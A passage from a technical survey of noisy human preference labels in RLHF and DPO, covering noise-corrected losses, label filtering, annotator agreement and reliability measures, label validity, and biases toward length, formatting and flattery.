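The accuracy ratio is 0.85 in both lower rows, but in the last row the reward model learns the opposite of what people want. Collecting more data in the same way would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Errors in one direction most easily reverse close preferences. Ten such errors are enough to produce a tie in this example, whereas an 80–20 preference would take 30.

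*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random label errors with errors that favour shorter responses by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with labels flipped in each way. Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO and the strongest existing method tested for handling noise, did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based flips reached 20%. The paper's own method held up better. It gives less weight to pairs whose preference margin shrinks sharply under a small, deliberately unfavourable change to the policy.

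Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise made little difference, but they tested only random flips, mistakes on close pairs and random errors in the reward scores, none of which consistently favours one kind of response. An error rate is informative only alongside the kind of response the errors favour, so an audit should separately report how often the wrong label favours, for example, the longer response.

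### Correcting the loss for noise

If the flips are random and their rate is known, training can compensate for them. Write $L(y_w,y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $L(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss with

$$\hat L_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 1.5, the ordinary loss was 0.20 for a right label and 1.70 for a wrong one. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 1.70)/0.6 = −0.30 for a right label and 2.20 for a wrong one. Four fifths of the labels are right, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, the same as the ordinary loss for a right label. The correction works for the dataset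 as a whole and does not identify which labels are wrong. Each wrong label affects training more than it did before the correction, but the right labels outweigh it.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on a model that completes film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's scores as the truth and flipped 40% of the labels. The corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the correction raised DPO's average win rate with the Llama model from 71.4% to 84.7%. When they applied it to reward models instead, the average hardly changed, from 75.5% to 75.7%.

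The flip rate $\varepsilon$ has to come from somewhere. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known, and in practice they tune it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports supplying the loss with the true rate, which is possible only if the experimenter did the flipping. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose a different loss to get round this problem:

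$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is a guess at the flip rate. It nearly ignores pairs whose labels strongly contradict what the model has learned, which are the ones that pull hardest in ordinary training. They prove that the result is still correct if the guess is too high, so a developer can simply guess on the high side. In their tests, this loss gave higher average win rates than the earlier correction, for both policies and reward models.

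However, the proof assumes that one response in every pair is certainly better, so any split among careful annotators must come from errors. Suppose again that the true split is 80–20 and the observed split is 68–32. Guessing an error rate of 20% recovers the true 80%, but guessing 30% gives (0.68 − 0.30)/0.40 = 95% and increases the reward gap from 1.39 to 2.94. A policy trained with the 30% guess would almost never give the response that 20% of people actually prefer.

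No choice of loss function can fully separate labelling mistakes from real differences in taste, because an observed 80–20 split looks the same whether a fifth of people have different tastes or everyone agrees and a fifth of the labels are mistakes. Telling the two apart requires extra information, such as gold pairs on which everyone agrees or repeated judgements by the same annotator.

### Finding and removing wrong labels

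Developers can also try to find and remove wrong labels before training. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audited five open datasets used for DPO by scoring both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The fifth dataset, which consists of programming tasks, had a higher rate, perhaps because broken code is easier to recognise. A second reward model gave similar results. The other 20 to 30% of pairs are not necessarily labelling errors. In HelpSteer, for example, most of the reward gaps were close to zero, so many of the disagreements may be about responses of nearly equal quality.

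Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets and kept only pairs that had well-written prompts and whose labels matched the reward model's ranking, after applying some further filters. The filtered dataset was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks when trained on it, compared with 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO. The model scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (61.5, compared with 56.8), but was worse at following instructions and writing code. They then put back 20,000 pairs, mostly in mathematics and code, including some with prompts of only average quality. This raised the average score to 56.0. Filtering by quality and reward alone had helped little, partly because it also removed useful kinds of task.

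The size of the gap between the rewards a model gives two responses helps separate likely labeling errors from close calls. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their gaps for each pair. The average contradicted the label in about 25% of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. When the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set, it agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs where the average gap most strongly supported the label, 54% of those with a gap near zero, and 16% of those where the gap most strongly contradicted the label. Reversing the most strongly contradicted labels made the data more useful for training a reward model, but reversing labels with gaps near zero would be little better than chance.

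For the policy, removing suspect pairs is usually safer than reversing them, because reversing a correctly labeled pair creates a wrong label, while removing it only loses a good pair. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods by training Llama3-8B with DPO on four datasets and scoring its responses with another reward model. The best method by this score removed every pair in which most of six public reward models scored the rejected response higher. It raised the average score on all four datasets, for example from 6.0 to 7.3 on HH-RLHF. Reversing the same pairs raised the score only on HH-RLHF, and on SafeRLHF it cut the score from 6.3 to 3.2.

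Some of these results are hard to explain. On SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models opposed also cut the score to 3.3, although those labels should be the most likely to be wrong. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because reward models both cleaned the data and scored the results. Yeh and Li therefore also had GPT-4o compare policies trained on the cleaned data with policies trained on the original data. The policies trained on data cleaned by majority vote won or tied 71% of the time on HH-RLHF and 77% on SafeRLHF. A method that kept only the pairs with the most complex prompts, without using the labels, reached 76% and 78%. An improvement after filtering is therefore not evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

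## Consistency between annotators and within one annotator

Developers can show the same pair of responses to another person to measure agreement between people, or to the same person again later to measure how stable that person's judgement is. Few preference datasets support the second comparison, because annotators rarely see the same pair twice.

### Agreement between people

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Some of this agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, writes $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement one would expect if both annotators chose at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is then

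$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the first response half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement if one label is rare. If two annotators each mark 90% of responses as harmless, they would agree by chance 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so if they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.17. This mostly affects safety labels, because in preference pairs, shuffling the order of the responses keeps the two choices balanced.

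Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing labels and graded scores. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For a plain choice, disagreement is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.5 = 0.46, the same as kappa. For graded scores, researchers often use the squared difference.

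Alpha depends on how one codes the labels. The three annotators of the HelpSteer3 record gave −1, −3 and −2. They disagree completely if each score is a separate category, and agree completely if only the direction counts. With squared differences, −3 and −1 are as far apart as −1 and 1, although only −1 and 1 favour different responses. It is better to report agreement on direction and agreement on strength separately.

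Low agreement can also come from differences over when to call a tie. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out the person who agreed least with the others, which raises alpha whether that person was careless or had different tastes. The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68.

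Researchers usually call a value like 0.47 "moderate", but James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted. A single figure can also hide how agreement varies with time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, with an overall kappa of 0.76. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart.

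Averages over many labels are far more stable than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, compared average preferences between random halves of its human data and found a reliability of about 0.97. These averages are reliable enough to rank types of advertisement, but a reward model may learn from only one label per pair.

### From agreement to accuracy

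Suppose that one response in every pair is truly better, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability $p$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P_o = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Setting this to 0.73 gives $p = (1+\sqrt{0.46})/2$, or 84%. The majority of three such annotators is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or 93%. A kappa of 0.46 would therefore be compatible with quite accurate data. The equation has a second solution, 16%, so annotators who are usually wrong could produce the same agreement.

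The calculation fails if annotators share a bias. Suppose that in a quarter of pairs the worse response is longer and more confident, and each annotator prefers it 84% of the time. In the other pairs, each prefers the better response 84% of the time. Agreement is still 73%, but each annotator is right only 67% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 72% of the time. Adding more annotators cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 75%.

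It also fails if people want different things. Suppose 84% of people prefer one response, 16% prefer the other, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people chosen at random again agree 73% of the time.

| Source of disagreement | Agreement between two people | One annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Same person repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 73% | 84% | 93% | 73% |
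| Independent errors and a shared bias | 73% | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| Different tastes, no errors | 73% | No single right answer | No single right answer | 100% |

### Asking the same person again

As the last column of the table shows, a repeat can distinguish differences of taste from random errors, though it cannot reveal a shared bias. Write $a$ for the agreement between different people and $s$ for the share of repeated pairs on which one person makes the same choice. If everyone is equally stable, two people with the same preference agree with probability $s$, and two with opposite preferences agree with probability $1-s$. The chance $m$ that two annotators really have the same preference is then

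$$m = \frac{a+s-1}{2s-1}.$$

If $a$ is 73%, a repeat rate of 73% gives $m = 1$, so all the disagreement is noise. A repeat rate of 90% gives $m = 0.79$, so two annotators really want different responses about a fifth of the time.

The rate at which people repeat their own preference judgments can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is very small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but the participants were judging answers to their own questions.

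Strength of preference also predicts agreement between annotators. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, held out one annotator's score at a time in HelpSteer3. They kept only the cases in which the remaining annotators all favoured the same response, and averaged the strength of their scores. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

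Perfect agreement in 3,929 votes is suspicious. It would be guaranteed if the released data left out pairs with scores more than two points apart, because any pair with two scores of 2 and one of −1 would have been removed. The retest is better evidence that preference strength is informative, though it is small.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a person's consistency over time as the share of $n$ repeated items on which the two answers $r_1$ and $r_2$ match:

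$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r_1(i) = r_2(i)\big].$$

Scores out of 100 count as a match if they are within 15 points of each other. The same formula works for two other checks. A framing check rewords the question without changing its meaning, and an order check swaps the two responses. The order check has to compare which response the annotator chose, not its position, because someone who always picks the response on the left would look perfectly consistent by position while choosing a different response after every swap.

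Researchers can check the effects of time and order together. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. If someone's answers stay the same, neither time nor order matters much. If they change, researchers cannot tell the cause from the combined check.

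Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to identify only the least consistent annotators, since someone whose true consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%.

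### Answers without a preference

Some labels may not express any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from survey research, where people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. The researchers distinguish four types of response. The last column of the table shows how they classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt.

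| Type | What the annotator does | Suggested handling | Cases in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the response or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
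| Genuine preference | Has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Use for training and preserve differences between people | 1 |

One annotator scored a model's reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain such a range. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. They call this a constructed preference, because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

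The greeting's scores may also have differed because PRISM's participants scored several models' responses side by side, so the same reply could look better or worse depending on the others. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which topics people can have preferences about. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but this follows largely from how they defined the category.

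To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were. The median annotator's rate of inconsistency was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

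These rates do not reliably estimate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved the same response, and people can reasonably give different scores to different responses. The PRISM rate also depends on which pairs one counts, and is 54.9% in an appendix that uses 43,933 similar pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its counterpart asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils.

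The other three pairs in PluriHarms are better evidence because the two prompts in each make nearly the same request. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating for that pair also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. The wording therefore shifted the group's ratings in one direction, and averaging over more people would not remove the effect.

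Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the group's verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that removing the less consistent half flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

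The appendix gives different numbers for this last result. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is 11%, and the two counts together are 18.7%. The headline figure therefore appears to combine two separate comparisons. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also change some close verdicts, but the paper does not report how many.

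The measure of inconsistency is also flawed because prompts within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones can look inconsistent. Removing such annotators would make the verdicts stricter but not more accurate.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model. They discuss the objection that researchers need only a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item. They agree that such models exist, but argue that a label with no information needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms was associated with more permissive ratings, which a standard noise model handles badly.

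The objection is partly right, since a model with a parameter for each annotator can represent someone who is consistently permissive. But the model cannot estimate from a single label whether that person would give the same answer on another day. Both approaches need repeated judgements, which most preference datasets lack.

### Estimating reliability from overlapping labels

Without repeats or gold labels, researchers can still estimate how reliable each annotator is if several people label the same pairs. Return to the assumption of one true label and independent errors. Let annotator $i$ be right with probability $p_i$, and let $a_{ij}$ be the agreement between annotators $i$ and $j$. Then

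$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Three annotators give three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies if each annotator is right more than half the time. For example, if the first and second agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then the first is right 90% of the time, the second 80%, and the third 70%.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general method that dates from 1979. For each annotator, the method estimates a table showing how likely they are to give each label when the true answer is the first response, the second response or a tie. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses the guess to estimate the tables, and then uses the tables to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

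A reliable annotator can outvote two others. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and prefers Response 1, while two people who are right 60% of the time prefer Response 2. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that Response 1 is better is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.80.$$

Huang and colleagues score each annotator by the probability of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible answers, so random guessing scores 0.33. The 227 annotators of MultiPref averaged 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability.

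In HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from NVIDIA, the six scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. Each score may therefore reflect the work of many people.

They then used the estimates to choose training labels, dropped pairs whose most likely answer was a tie, and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. The estimated share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%. They tested the method on two models with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all six cases, by 0.9 to 7.0 percentage points. On Arena Hard, it rose in four cases and fell slightly in two.

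These gains do not show that low-scoring annotators were wrong, because the method assumes one true answer and so gives a low score to someone with unusual but stable tastes. The tests also measured chat quality, not honesty or safety. With HelpSteer2, the method raised the unadjusted win rate of DPO-trained Llama from 29.0% to only 29.4%, below the 31.6% that the model scored before any of this training.

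### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, drop the assumption of a single true answer. They describe the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\; \beta_j,\; \rho_i,\; \sigma_{ijt}).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the interpretation that people share, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own lasting difference from it. $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ covers the annotator's general tendencies, such as carelessness or strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers temporary influences, such as tiredness. For a preference pair, $\delta_{ij}$ could be one person's lasting taste for short answers, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ could be the effect of misreading a line of code.

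They tested the idea on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, was valid, without knowing who had written it.

Whether errors varied more between items or between annotators depended on what counted as the truth. When the consensus was the truth, the standard deviations on the model's log-odds scale were 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. When each annotator's own later judgement was the truth, they were 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Annotators were far more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items, but slightly less likely to reject their own earlier label.

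Chew and colleagues also offer a test of whether annotators share one truth. It measures how much the chance of accepting a label depends on the item, the person judging the label, the person who wrote it, and the pairing of those two people. If annotators share one truth, the item should matter most. If they hold different interpretations, some pairs of people should consistently accept each other's labels more often than other pairs do.

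In their data, the judge accounted for 49% of the variance these four sources explain, the item for 40%, the pairing for 10% and the writer for 1%. They conclude that the task fits individual truths better. But the judge's large share may only mean that some people were stricter than others. The pairing's share is the clearest sign of different interpretations, but it is small and comes from four people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

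### Whether to keep or filter disagreement

The argument for filtering is that majority labels make a contested pair look certain. As Huang and colleagues point out, a vote of 3 to 2 usually produces the same training pair as a vote of 5 to 0, so the model learns both with equal confidence. Giving contested pairs less weight reduces the damage from noise, but it also reduces the influence of subjects on which people really differ.

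Developers can keep the pair and avoid false certainty by storing all five labels as separate records. With a 3–2 split, the Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest at a reward gap of ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41, where the model gives the preferred response a 60% chance of winning. The separate records preserve the size of the split but not its cause, and one score per response still cannot represent two groups who want different things.

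The argument for keeping disagreement is strongest when annotators on each side give the same answer if asked again. If annotators disagree with each other much more than with themselves, removing the minority's answers settles a question of values as if it were quality control. The effect on the minority then depends on whose views the dataset samples. Little of the disagreement is worth keeping if annotators contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

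A model trained on individual labels may still fail to learn minority views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual people's ratings on 46 datasets. The algorithms made larger errors for people who disagreed more with others, and they were not significantly more accurate for people who had supplied more labels. Dissenters may be hard to predict because the algorithms favour common opinions or because dissenters' labels are noisier, and the study had no retests to separate these explanations.

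Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. They base this on a correlation and did not test whether better guidelines would help. Guidelines can also make annotators agree on the wrong thing, such as rewarding a confident tone when the developers wanted accuracy.

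## Whether a label measures the quality intended

Annotators who share a bias can agree with one another and give the same answers when asked again. Neither kind of consistency therefore establishes validity, which is how well a label measures the quality the developers want. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the question of validity comes before the question of how to combine people's answers, since some answers express no preference at all.

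### From a concept to a label

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or how democratic a country is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt their method to AI. It has four steps:

1. Narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition, and say which observable signs count towards it.
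2. Turn the definition into instruments, such as guidelines, a choice of annotators and a rule for combining their answers.
3. Apply the instruments to the data.
4. Test whether the results are valid.

Suppose a developer wants a model that gives good answers to medical questions. "Good" could mean correct, reassuring or easy to follow. The developer might define the better answer as the one with fewer false claims that could harm a reader, with clarity as the tie-breaker. The developer would then write guidelines that tell annotators to check the claims first, and would need annotators who can check them. If the developer only asks which response is better, each annotator chooses their own definition, and the label doesn't record which one.

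In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) apply the same theory to annotation, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who have worked on annotation projects. The table lists five kinds of validity they discuss, and the last column gives a possible check for preference data.

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look right? | Read a sample of pairs |
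| Content | Do the labels cover the whole concept? | See whether any pairs differ in honesty as well as helpfulness |
| Convergent | Do they match other valid measures of the concept? | Compare them with experts' fact checks |
| Discriminant | Do they track something unrelated? | Try to predict the label from length alone |
| Predictive | Do they predict what they should? | Train a model on them and test its honesty |

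Most of the researchers informally checked face validity by reading some labels, but didn't publish the result. They reported agreement instead, partly because outsiders expect it. Raising agreement can reduce validity. One interviewee's team, which annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, judged longer passages at a time to increase agreement. A stereotype that came up three times in an exchange then counted only once, although the repetition may matter to those who hear it.

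### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources. The examples here are for preference pairs.

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Told to run both programs, the annotator only skims them | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or filter them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions leave the answer open | Nothing says whether a rude correct answer beats a polite wrong one | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
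| Impossibility | The data lack the necessary information | The prompt refers to a file that the annotator cannot see | Reprocess the data or drop the pair |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | One of two poems is more moving | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
| Identity | The annotator belongs to the wrong population | A chatbot fills in a survey of human preferences | Filter annotators |

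All five can appear as disagreement with a gold label, but they often need different remedies. Retraining doesn't help an annotator judge a missing file. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as error, rejected the work of many annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of annotators would disagree just as much.

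Harvey and colleagues suggest two ways to tell the sources apart. The first is a "cannot be judged" option, which separates impossibility from ambiguity, and the second is repeat judgements, which they say separate ambiguity from subjectivity. The second test is doubtful, because someone who reads an unclear guideline the same way twice will give the same answer both times, as will someone with a firm preference. Clarifying the guideline and having people label the pairs again would be more informative, since disagreement caused by the wording should then shrink.

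They also propose the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguity, clearer instructions, which suits some tasks better than others. Clearer instructions can make people agree about poems only by specifying whose taste counts. If the developers want to learn what different people like, they don't need to remove the disagreement.

### Length, formatting, confidence and flattery

A common test of discriminant validity is to regress the label on features of the two responses. On Arena, where each response comes from a known model, the regression can take the form

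$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k d_k\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of each model, $d_k$ is the difference between the responses in feature $k$, such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature affects the vote. If $\gamma_k$ is zero, the feature has no effect on the vote after accounting for the strength of the models.

Arena first controlled for length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 each for headers and a very positive tone. With these features controlled, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat them 54% of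 the time. The very negative responses probably did well because some users had asked the model to insult them, so whether a tone is a fault depends on the prompt.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers flattery and confidence. Prolific, which recruits people for research, had members of the public in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models and pick a winner. A language model scored the conversations, and the analysis includes 49,383 votes. The table gives odds ratios for an advantage of one standard deviation in each feature. With an odds ratio of 1.12, a response that would otherwise win 50% of the time wins 53% of the time.

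| Feature | Without controlling for model strength | Controlling for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Responses that were more confident than the evidence supported also had a slight advantage. The better calibrated response had an odds ratio of 0.91, so it won about 48% of otherwise even comparisons.

Prolific concludes that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn more than double the real reward for flattery, and attributes the excess to weak models that happen to flatter. That explanation seems backwards, because weak models would lose more often, which would make the pooled figure too low. The figure falls when the regression controls for model strength, which suggests that the models scored as more flattering won more often. The smaller effect of 1.12 is safer to use, though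 it still depends on how the scoring model measures flattery.

Longer responses won more votes on Arena but slightly fewer in Prolific's data. The voters, models and dates all differ between the two analyses, so nobody can say which of these differences is responsible. Developers should measure the effect of length in their own data.

Regression also cannot separate length from what a longer answer contains. To separate them, researchers can rewrite a response so that only one feature changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair.

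Averaged over the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while reward models tended to choose them (+0.36). The bias in the reward models' training data was often small. When only one response in a pair used jargon, that response was labelled as better 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. Yet on jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in more than half the pairs, so a small bias in the labels does not guarantee a small bias in the model.

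Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human annotators with such a judge may add a bias that the humans did not have.

### Finding features that nobody thought to test

These tests find only features that a researcher has already thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts the features from the data in three steps.

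The method first turns each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result encodes how the responses differ, but not in a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, is then trained to reconstruct this difference from only 32 numbers, of which about four are non-zero for any pair. With so few numbers, each tends to represent a feature on which many pairs differ, and its sign shows which response has more of that feature.

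Next, a language model describes what five pairs with high values of a feature have in common, for instance "uses emojis". A second model marks which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

The last step is a regression on the labels. For feature $j$ with value $z_j$, and a difference in length $\ell$,

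$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

A positive $\beta_j$ means that annotators tended to choose responses with the feature when length is held equal. The first two steps do not use the labels, so developers can run them before paying for any annotation. They show which preferences the pairs can measure. In PRISM, responses to contentious prompts mainly differ in whether the model engages with the topic. In Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in five countries, the responses differ more in content, such as how much they say about the environment. If all the responses to a question take the same political stance, the labels cannot show whether people wanted a different one.

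Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some results for five of them. Each figure is the percentage-point change in how often a response wins when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
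| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some datasets contradict each other. Reddit and Arena voters favor jokes, but HH-RLHF annotators disfavor them. Arena voters also penalize refusals that HH-RLHF annotators reward. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward model has to learn from conflicting labels.

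The figures are correlations and can mislead. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the −34. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that responses often brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalise responses for mentioning sustainability even where it is relevant.

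The features are informative but incomplete. When used to predict labels, they achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's advantage over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some independent evidence also suggests that they reflect people's reasons. For 5,000 Community Alignment pairs with a written explanation, 60% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

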